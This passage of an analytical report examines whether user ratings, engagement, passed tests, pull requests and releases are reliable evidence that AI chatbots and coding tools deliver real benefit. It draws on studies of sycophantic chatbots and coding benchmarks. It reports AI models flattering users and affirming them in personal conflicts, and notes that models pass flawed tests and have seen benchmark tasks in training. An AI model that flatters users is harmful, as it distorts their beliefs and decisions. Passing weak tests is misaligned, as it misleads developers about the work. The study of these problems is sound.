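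The second experiment also varied whether participants thought a reply came from an AI or a human. Those who thought it came from an AI rated it lower, but it influenced their judgement just as much. A rating can therefore be a poor guide to how strongly advice affects someone, as well as to whether the effect is good.

These experiments have two weaknesses as evidence of harm. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also compared flattery with criticism, so we cannot tell how much of the difference came from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more apologetic.

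Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a flattering AI with a neutral one that presented several points of view without taking sides. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering AI did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral AI did. This suggests that part of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from the criticism. But Cheng and colleagues had left out a neutral condition because they found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. If Ibrahim and colleagues' participants did the same, the two conditions differed less than they appeared to.

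Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or were in a control group that used no AI. Throughout the study, those with the flattering AI rated their conversations as more helpful than the other AI users did, and more often intended to act on the advice. But they scored lower than the neutral group on one measure of benefit, satisfaction with real-life social interactions, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They did not spend less time with other people. The effect on satisfaction is small, and the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated.

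In another of their experiments, 391 people rated an AI on several kinds of support after one conversation. The flattering AI scored higher than the neutral one for emotional support and for making people feel good about themselves, but there was no clear difference for practical advice and new perspectives. Asking only whether a chat was helpful mixes these together, so a company that wants to know about the advice should at least ask about it specifically.

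People also choose flattery when they can compare it with the alternatives. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three styles without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to. Lee describes a similar result from Hall and Hart, who assigned 438 people to discuss a relationship problem with an agreeable, a challenging or an ordinary chatbot. Participants enjoyed the agreeable one more, but felt they learned more from the challenging one and wrote longer replies to it. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the agreeable one. Hall and Hart did not test whether participants had actually learned more.

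If a chatbot's goal is to comfort users, high ratings can be evidence that it succeeds, because feeling understood is itself a benefit. A person whose father has just died may want comfort, and a chatbot that offers counterarguments would be worse for them. This argument does not support a company that cites the same ratings as evidence that its chatbot gives good advice.

### Approval in real conversations

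People might be more careful in ordinary use than in situations that researchers have set up. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for ones that could lead users to believe something false or to let the AI make moral judgements or personal decisions for them. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind.

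Some users regretted sending personal messages that Claude had drafted, later saying things like "it wasn't me". But the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what a person did next. They also acknowledge that people may like to defer to someone else on some matters. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, which has an interest in the results.

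The most common severe problem, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. This is reassuring about the typical chat, but it makes an average rating nearly useless for detecting such cases. If one conversation in 1,000 does serious harm, changing all of those users' ratings from thumbs-down to thumbs-up would raise the approval rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

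### What Twitter users said they wanted

Many products infer approval from behaviour because few people rate anything. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this inference on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for example by replying or by lingering for two minutes. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. They then showed each participant both lists mixed in random order and asked whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

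Overall, users preferred the algorithm's choices to a chronological list, but by only 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological list by 0.18 standard deviations. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger and more hostility towards political opponents, and they left readers with a worse opinion of those opponents. Yet Twitter's A/B tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. Anyone who took time spent as a sign of satisfaction would have concluded that users also preferred the algorithm's political tweets, although users said they didn't.

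People's stated preferences are also only a proxy for what is good for them. Milli and colleagues re-ranked about 20 tweets for each person by that person's stated preferences. The new list was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it left out tweets from the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents remained about as common. A reader may prefer such a list and still end up worse informed.

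The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they judged tweets one at a time in a survey, which is not how people normally read them. The study also covered only a single moment, so it cannot show whether the algorithm had a lasting effect on anyone's opinions.

### OpenAI's statement on time spent

About three months after the rollback, OpenAI wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it judged its product less by clicks or time spent than by whether people leave having done what they came to do. It added that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. This is sensible, since a patient who understands their lab results after two minutes is better off than one who needs twenty.

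OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 ChatGPT users for a month. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the people who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already lonely may have used it more. Either explanation gives some further reason not to treat time spent as evidence that a user is doing well.

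OpenAI did not provide a metric for whether people did what they came for. It said that it tracks how regularly people return, from daily to monthly, and treats this as a sign that the product is useful. The company therefore stopped using one measure of engagement as its test of success but kept another. According to the employees, daily return rates had favoured the flattering update in April, so OpenAI already had a counterexample to the idea that regular return shows usefulness.

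OpenAI has continued to publicise its user numbers. In the same week as the statement, the head of ChatGPT announced that the product was on track for 700 million weekly users (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports record numbers of daily and weekly users and describes a cycle in which better products lead to wider adoption and more revenue. A company can report such numbers to investors without treating them as evidence of benefit. The internal target for daily users is harder to reconcile with the statement, because it gives staff a reason to prefer whichever version brings people back.

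### Retention, delayed surveys and measured outcomes

Following users for longer would reveal some failures that instant ratings miss, because people who act on bad advice, and realise where it came from, may stop using the product. But if flattery keeps bringing people back, a longer test will not expose it. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, people felt increasingly understood by the flattering AI. Low retention can also be a sign of success, since someone who uses a chatbot to win a dispute with their landlord may have no reason to open it again next month.

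A delayed survey gives people time to find out how things went. A month after a conversation, a company could ask a random sample of users whether they followed the advice and whether they would do so again. It should randomly assign users to the old or new version and survey both groups. No user can tell how their life would have gone with different advice, but comparing the groups can show the average difference between the versions.

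The main practical problem is that few users answer satisfaction surveys. If 200 out of 1,000 reply and 160 of them are satisfied, the share of all 1,000 who are satisfied could be anywhere from 16% to 96%. Flattery may also distort the answers. If a chatbot convinces someone that they were right in a dispute with a friend, they may blame the friend when the friendship ends and still recommend the chatbot.

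Measured outcomes depend less on the user's opinion. *Tailored to you* (2026), a paper on personalised chatbots, cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. Researchers could measure the effects of such advice, for example whether a debt shrank or a job application succeeded. Cheng and colleagues came closer to measuring outcomes when they counted apologies in their participants' letters.

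Researchers still have to choose which outcome to measure, and that choice can determine the result. Ibrahim and colleagues found lower satisfaction with social life but no change in the time people spent with others. If they had measured only the time, they would have found no harm. It is also unclear how to weigh the lower satisfaction against the better mood the same people reported after their chats.

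Detecting a change in a rare harm requires a test with very many users. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, detecting a rise from 0.07% to 0.077% would take more than two million users per version, even if every case could be recognised correctly.

### When ratings are good evidence

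The defenders' best evidence from the GPT-4o case is Hill and Valentino-DeVries's report that ChatGPT's most vocal users complained about the flattery as soon as the update came out, and that by Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw it. The users' complaints were a better guide than the metrics. But these users could name the problem because they wrote about it, whereas the people in the A/B test had mainly supplied clicks. The users who complained may also have been unusually critical. Developers should read what users write as well as count their ratings.

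OpenAI's observation about the thumbs-down also suggests that disapproval is better evidence of failure than approval is of success. People rarely object to an answer that helped them, although some do object to an unwelcome truth.

Ratings should be most accurate when users can check the result before rating it. For example, they can see whether a spreadsheet formula produces the right total, or read a shortened version of their own letter. Sharma and colleagues' data fit this view, since risky conversations were concentrated in personal areas such as relationships and health and were less common in technical ones. Even in technical work, though, a user can approve of a formula that later fails on new data.

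None of these studies compares ratings with independently measured benefit across many kinds of task or for longer than three weeks. The claim that ratings are reliable for checkable tasks is plausible, but it rests mainly on reasoning and on a lack of reported harm. The available experiments on personal advice count against relying on ratings, both immediately and over a few weeks.

A company could test how well approval matches benefit in its own product by finding out which users benefited in a random sample of conversations, then comparing the results with the ratings for each type of task. It would have to repeat the test after any substantial change to the model. In the invented example above, 77% of the people who approved of the old version had received useful advice, compared with 64% for the flattering version. A company that relied on its earlier test would therefore overestimate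 how often a thumbs-up for the flattering version meant that the user had received useful advice.

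## Do passed tests and higher output show that useful work is done?

Software developers can check their work in ways that people who take personal advice from a chatbot cannot. They can run a program, ask a colleague to read the code, and later count how many people use the product. This has let researchers compare easy measures of programming work with measures closer to its goal, useful software.

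Most changes to a program go through the same stages. A developer or an AI tool writes code, saves it in batches called commits, and tests it. The developer then opens a pull request, which asks the project's maintainers to accept the change. If they approve, they merge it into the main code. From time to time they publish the accumulated changes as a release, which people may or may not use. Each stage is closer to the goal than the one before, but it takes longer to observe and depends on more than the AI tool.

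### Code written

The most direct measure of a coding tool's output is how much code it writes. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling of its research speed due to AI. Both findings are the company's own, and they are compatible. Suppose a research team spends 30% of its time writing code, and an AI tool does 80% of that work without taking up any of the team's time. The team saves 24% of its time and works about 1.3 times as fast. Even if the tool wrote all the code, the team would work only about 1.4 times as fast, because people would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results.

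Some analysts convert code into time saved by asking how long an engineer would have needed to write it without AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation, made such an estimate using language models as judges, and warns that it gives an upper bound because engineers without AI would have built less or something different. For example, an engineer might spend an hour with an AI tool on an interactive chart that would take ten hours by hand. If the engineer would otherwise have made a plain table in two hours, the tool saved one hour and produced something nicer, but the estimate would count nine hours saved.

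### Tests passed

A test shows whether code does a particular thing, so passed tests are better evidence of useful work than the amount of code. SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known coding benchmark, has 500 tasks taken from real problems reported to 12 open-source projects. The model gets the project's code and a description of the problem and edits the code to fix it. The benchmark then runs the project's own tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that a conceptually correct change can still fail, for instance because the model renamed a function that the tests call by its old name.

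The benchmark's designers had tried to prevent such problems by having three software developers check each task. Epoch AI had estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were still faulty, and now labels the whole benchmark "Flawed". In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed, and reported that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training.

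OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of this benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and a separate review, with five software engineers per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they would have missed any faults in the others.

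The faults push scores in opposite directions. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, so they fail good code and understate what a model can do. Others check too little, so they pass unfinished code and overstate how useful it is. Suppose a model writes a correct fix for 50 of 100 tasks, including 35 of the 70 that have sound tests. If 20 of the remaining tasks have tests that fail every fix and 10 have tests that pass anything, the model scores 45. If those two numbers are swapped, it scores 55. Knowing that 30% of the tasks are broken therefore doesn't show whether a score is too high or too low.

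The faults in SWE-Bench Pro cannot all have lowered scores. If about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some broken ones, which account for at least 10 points of its score. It may have passed them because the tests were weak, or because it guessed or remembered what the tests required.

### Changes merged

Code can also pass a sound test even though no project would accept it. In March 2026 METR published a study of how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 written by humans. METR did not tell them which were which. All but 31 of the AI changes had passed the benchmark's tests.

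The projects had merged all 47 human changes, but the maintainers now accepted only 68% of them. METR treats this as a sign of how much maintainers' judgements vary, and divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. Its published results imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks on average, and that maintainers would accept their changes on about 23%. Dividing 23% by 0.68 gives about 34%, 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests.

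The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The 68% acceptance rate for human changes comes from only 47 changes, and METR's results do not account for the uncertainty in that figure. If the true rate were 55%, the gap would be about 16 points, and if it were 81%, about 30. METR also assumes that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 tasks and found one where the tests had rejected a good change. But it did not choose those tasks at random, and with so few, the true share of tasks where this happens could be nearly a fifth. OpenAI's audit is a reason to suspect that the share is higher than METR found, which would make the gap smaller.

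The maintainers rejected some changes only for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which a developer could often fix quickly. Other changes passed the tests but broke something else in the program or did not fix the reported problem. Even when METR counted a change as a success if maintainers thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the models' scores were only about half their automated scores.

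Each model had one attempt at each task and could not revise its work, whereas human developers usually get comments and try again. METR therefore does not claim that the models cannot write acceptable code, and thinks better instructions might solve many of the problems. The reviews were also somewhat artificial, because maintainers looked at old problems without their usual automated checks and may have recognised changes that their projects had already merged. But METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI changes.

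METR also does not claim that benchmarks are useless for comparing models, though its data suggest some caution even there. It estimated the length of task that each model could complete half the time, using either the automated score or the maintainers' decisions. GPT-5 ranked second of the five models by automated score, at 39 minutes, but tied for last by maintainers' decisions, at 2 minutes, because maintainers disliked the quality of its code. METR considers these estimates unstable, so they are a weak basis for ranking the models either way.

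The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and METR notes that later models might do better. Evidence from a company that used later models suggests that they do, although human developers at the company could correct the code before anyone reviewed it.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their number of merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the earlier level. By then the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

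Some of the rise may have had causes other than AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using the tools, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that a developer using AI as much as people did in April 2026 produced 46% more pull requests than before. Two stricter methods gave average gains of 14% to 18%, and one of those results could be due to chance. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

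Because the company had made pull requests a public target, its engineers had a reason to inflate the count, but the study found little sign that they did. Each developer's count began to rise when that developer started using AI, not when the company announced the target to everyone. The typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, whereas splitting work to raise the count would have made pull requests smaller. The added work included a disproportionate share of new features and bug fixes, and longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

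These checks make deliberate inflation unlikely but, as He and colleagues say, do not show that the added code was valuable. Bug fixes increased, for example, but developers might have been clearing old faults or repairing new ones that AI had introduced, and the data do not show which.

The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues call this essentially flat, but it also means that the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed about the same. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but developers undo a change only when someone notices a problem, and code that is hard to maintain may not cause trouble until much later.

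A steady merge rate is weaker evidence of steady quality than it appears, because a colleague was less likely to have looked at merged code in 2026 than in 2024. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. Each human reviewer also had about twice as many pull requests to review.

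Other data suggest that the change extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code over time, whether or not the code showed traces of AI. They may have been paying less attention, or the code may have become longer without containing more to discuss. The study also found that humans reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than others, typically by 8.1 percentage points, but the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted the weight given to each contributor. It is therefore hard to attribute the lower review rate to AI use itself.

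### Time saved

A count of pull requests does not show how long the work took. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to measure how AI affected the time 16 experienced open-source developers spent on tasks. The developers listed tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after months of using it they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

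That result applies to the tools of early 2025, and METR no longer expects it to hold. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, corrects posts that presented the 18% as proof of a productivity boost.

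METR considers its new figures unreliable and probably too low, because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

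Leaving tasks out of a trial can hide most of an effect. Suppose ten tasks take equally long by hand, and AI halves the time for four of them and saves 5% on the other six. The average saving is 23%, but if developers keep the first four out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 5%.

Working with agents also made time harder to measure. METR found that some developers worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken. Others abandoned tasks when they were not allowed to use AI. Partly from talking to participants, METR believes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considers its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

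Surveys avoid these problems but depend on people's impressions. In a survey by METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perception and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Respondents estimated value, while the trials measured time, so both results could be right. But after the 2025 trial, developers' confidence that AI helps them is weak evidence unless another measure supports it.

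### Products released

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the effect of AI tools at several stages of production, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier. The table shows their estimates for 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. It combines the effects of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

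| Measure | Level compared with before adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A company that reported commits could therefore claim a 180% increase, while one that reported releases could claim 30%. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because the release figure leaves out agents that work alone, which cannot publish a release. Without those agents, commits rise by about 140%, still far more than 30%.

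The developers were not randomly assigned to use AI, and people may take up a new tool just as they start a busy project. To gauge this effect, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Docker, a popular non-AI tool. Their commits settled at 23% above the earlier level, so busy periods could explain some of the rise in commits but not most of it. The result for releases is less robust. Among users of agents that work alongside a developer, releases rose by 29% for those using Anthropic's Claude Code, but hardly at all for those using the GitHub and OpenAI tools.

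Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect by human bottlenecks. AI writes code quickly, but people still have to review it, combine it with other work and prepare it for release. In their model, if output at one stage is multiplied by *A* and human effort at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage is multiplied by:

*G* = (θ*A*^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

θ measures how much the next stage depends on output from the one before, and σ measures how easily that output can replace human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete data are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3. With these values, *G* can never exceed 1.59, so even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by at most 59%. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula five times, once for each later stage, gives a predicted 9% rise in releases, close to the measured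 rise of 10%.

This close match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Demirer and colleagues chose the two values to fit these figures, and they describe the model as highly stylised. Padding could also produce part of the pattern, since lines will rise much more than anything else if AI writes longer code for the same job. Demirer and colleagues reply that padding would not inflate counts of commits, pull requests or releases, and that the increases in these also shrink from stage to stage. This is a good reply for the later stages, but it leaves open how much of the huge rise in lines was useful. Releases are an imperfect measure too, because a release with twice as many improvements still counts as one.

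### Products used

Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people used the new software. Monthly launches on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 before early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Launches of Chrome browser extensions also rose, and a long decline on Google's Android store stopped. But total use in an app's first three months did not rise on any of these stores. The researchers had to judge use by the number of ratings on Apple's store and by downloads on the other two.

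The share of new apps that almost nobody used also grew. On Apple's store, the share with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues conclude from this that the extra apps did not even help by meeting some people's needs better than the old ones, which seems too strong. If the share with at least 10 ratings falls from 21% to 14% while launches double, the number of apps that reach 10 ratings rises by a third. An app with few ratings may also be very useful to a few people.

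Flat usage is strong evidence against using the number of launches to show benefit. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the new apps, because users have limited attention. If twice as many equally good apps compete for the same users, each will get about half the use. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish this effect from a fall in quality.

### Benefits that come later or elsewhere

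Defenders of the tools can reply that it is too early to judge. He et al. point out that firms that bought computers from the 1970s to the 1990s became more productive only after reorganising their work and training their staff. At the company they studied, the estimated gain in pull requests grew from 1.51 times after three months of AI use to 1.99 times after nine. The app store data cover barely a year of agent use, and people can take a long time to discover a new app.

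The gains from AI coding tools may be growing because developers get more practice and firms reorganise their work, or because the models improve. Demirer and colleagues examined developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The effect on their commits fell at first, levelled off, and rose sharply once Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5. Early users of autocomplete, whose model stayed the same, showed no such growth. This suggests that better models contribute more to the growth than practice does. A study by He and colleagues could not separate the two explanations, because use of the tools was growing so fast that even an invented release date seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones. A firm can expect more from the tools it already has if practice and reorganisation matter most, but if models matter most, its current results may already show most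 of what those tools can do for it.

These studies may also all have missed some benefits. Demirer and colleagues do not cover software that businesses write for their own use, such as a small program that saves an accountant an hour a week but is never released or downloaded. Downsides can be just as hard to see. At the company that doubled its pull requests, the count of merged changes did not reflect the extra work for reviewers or the spending on Claude Code, which rose more than tenfold per pull request in nine months.

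Few evaluations would detect either kind of effect. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias et al., 2025) reviewed 84 papers that evaluated AI agents. It reports that 83% used technical metrics such as task success, 30% used economic ones, and only 5% followed results over time. These figures are approximate at best, because the review also reports that 96% of academic papers and 87% of industry papers used technical metrics. Both shares are higher than the overall 83%, which is possible only if many papers were neither academic nor industry.

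The claim that users are slow to find new apps is the easiest to test. Researchers could compare the use of apps launched in 2025 with that of apps launched in 2023 when each group is three months, one year and two years old. If the claim is right, the 2025 group's use should rise relative to the 2023 group's at each later age. If relative use stays the same for two years, slow discovery is a poor explanation.

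Testing for benefits inside firms would take an experiment. METR's experience suggests that few developers would now agree to work without AI, but a large firm could randomly choose which teams get a new tool or a bigger budget several months before the others. Before starting, it would decide which results matter, such as how long customers wait for a fix, how often the service breaks down, how many hours go into maintenance, and how many new features customers still use after six months. For internal software, it could pick 200 merged changes at random and ask their intended users whether they still use them and how they would manage without them. Anyone who claims a benefit would also have to say in advance how large it will be and by when.
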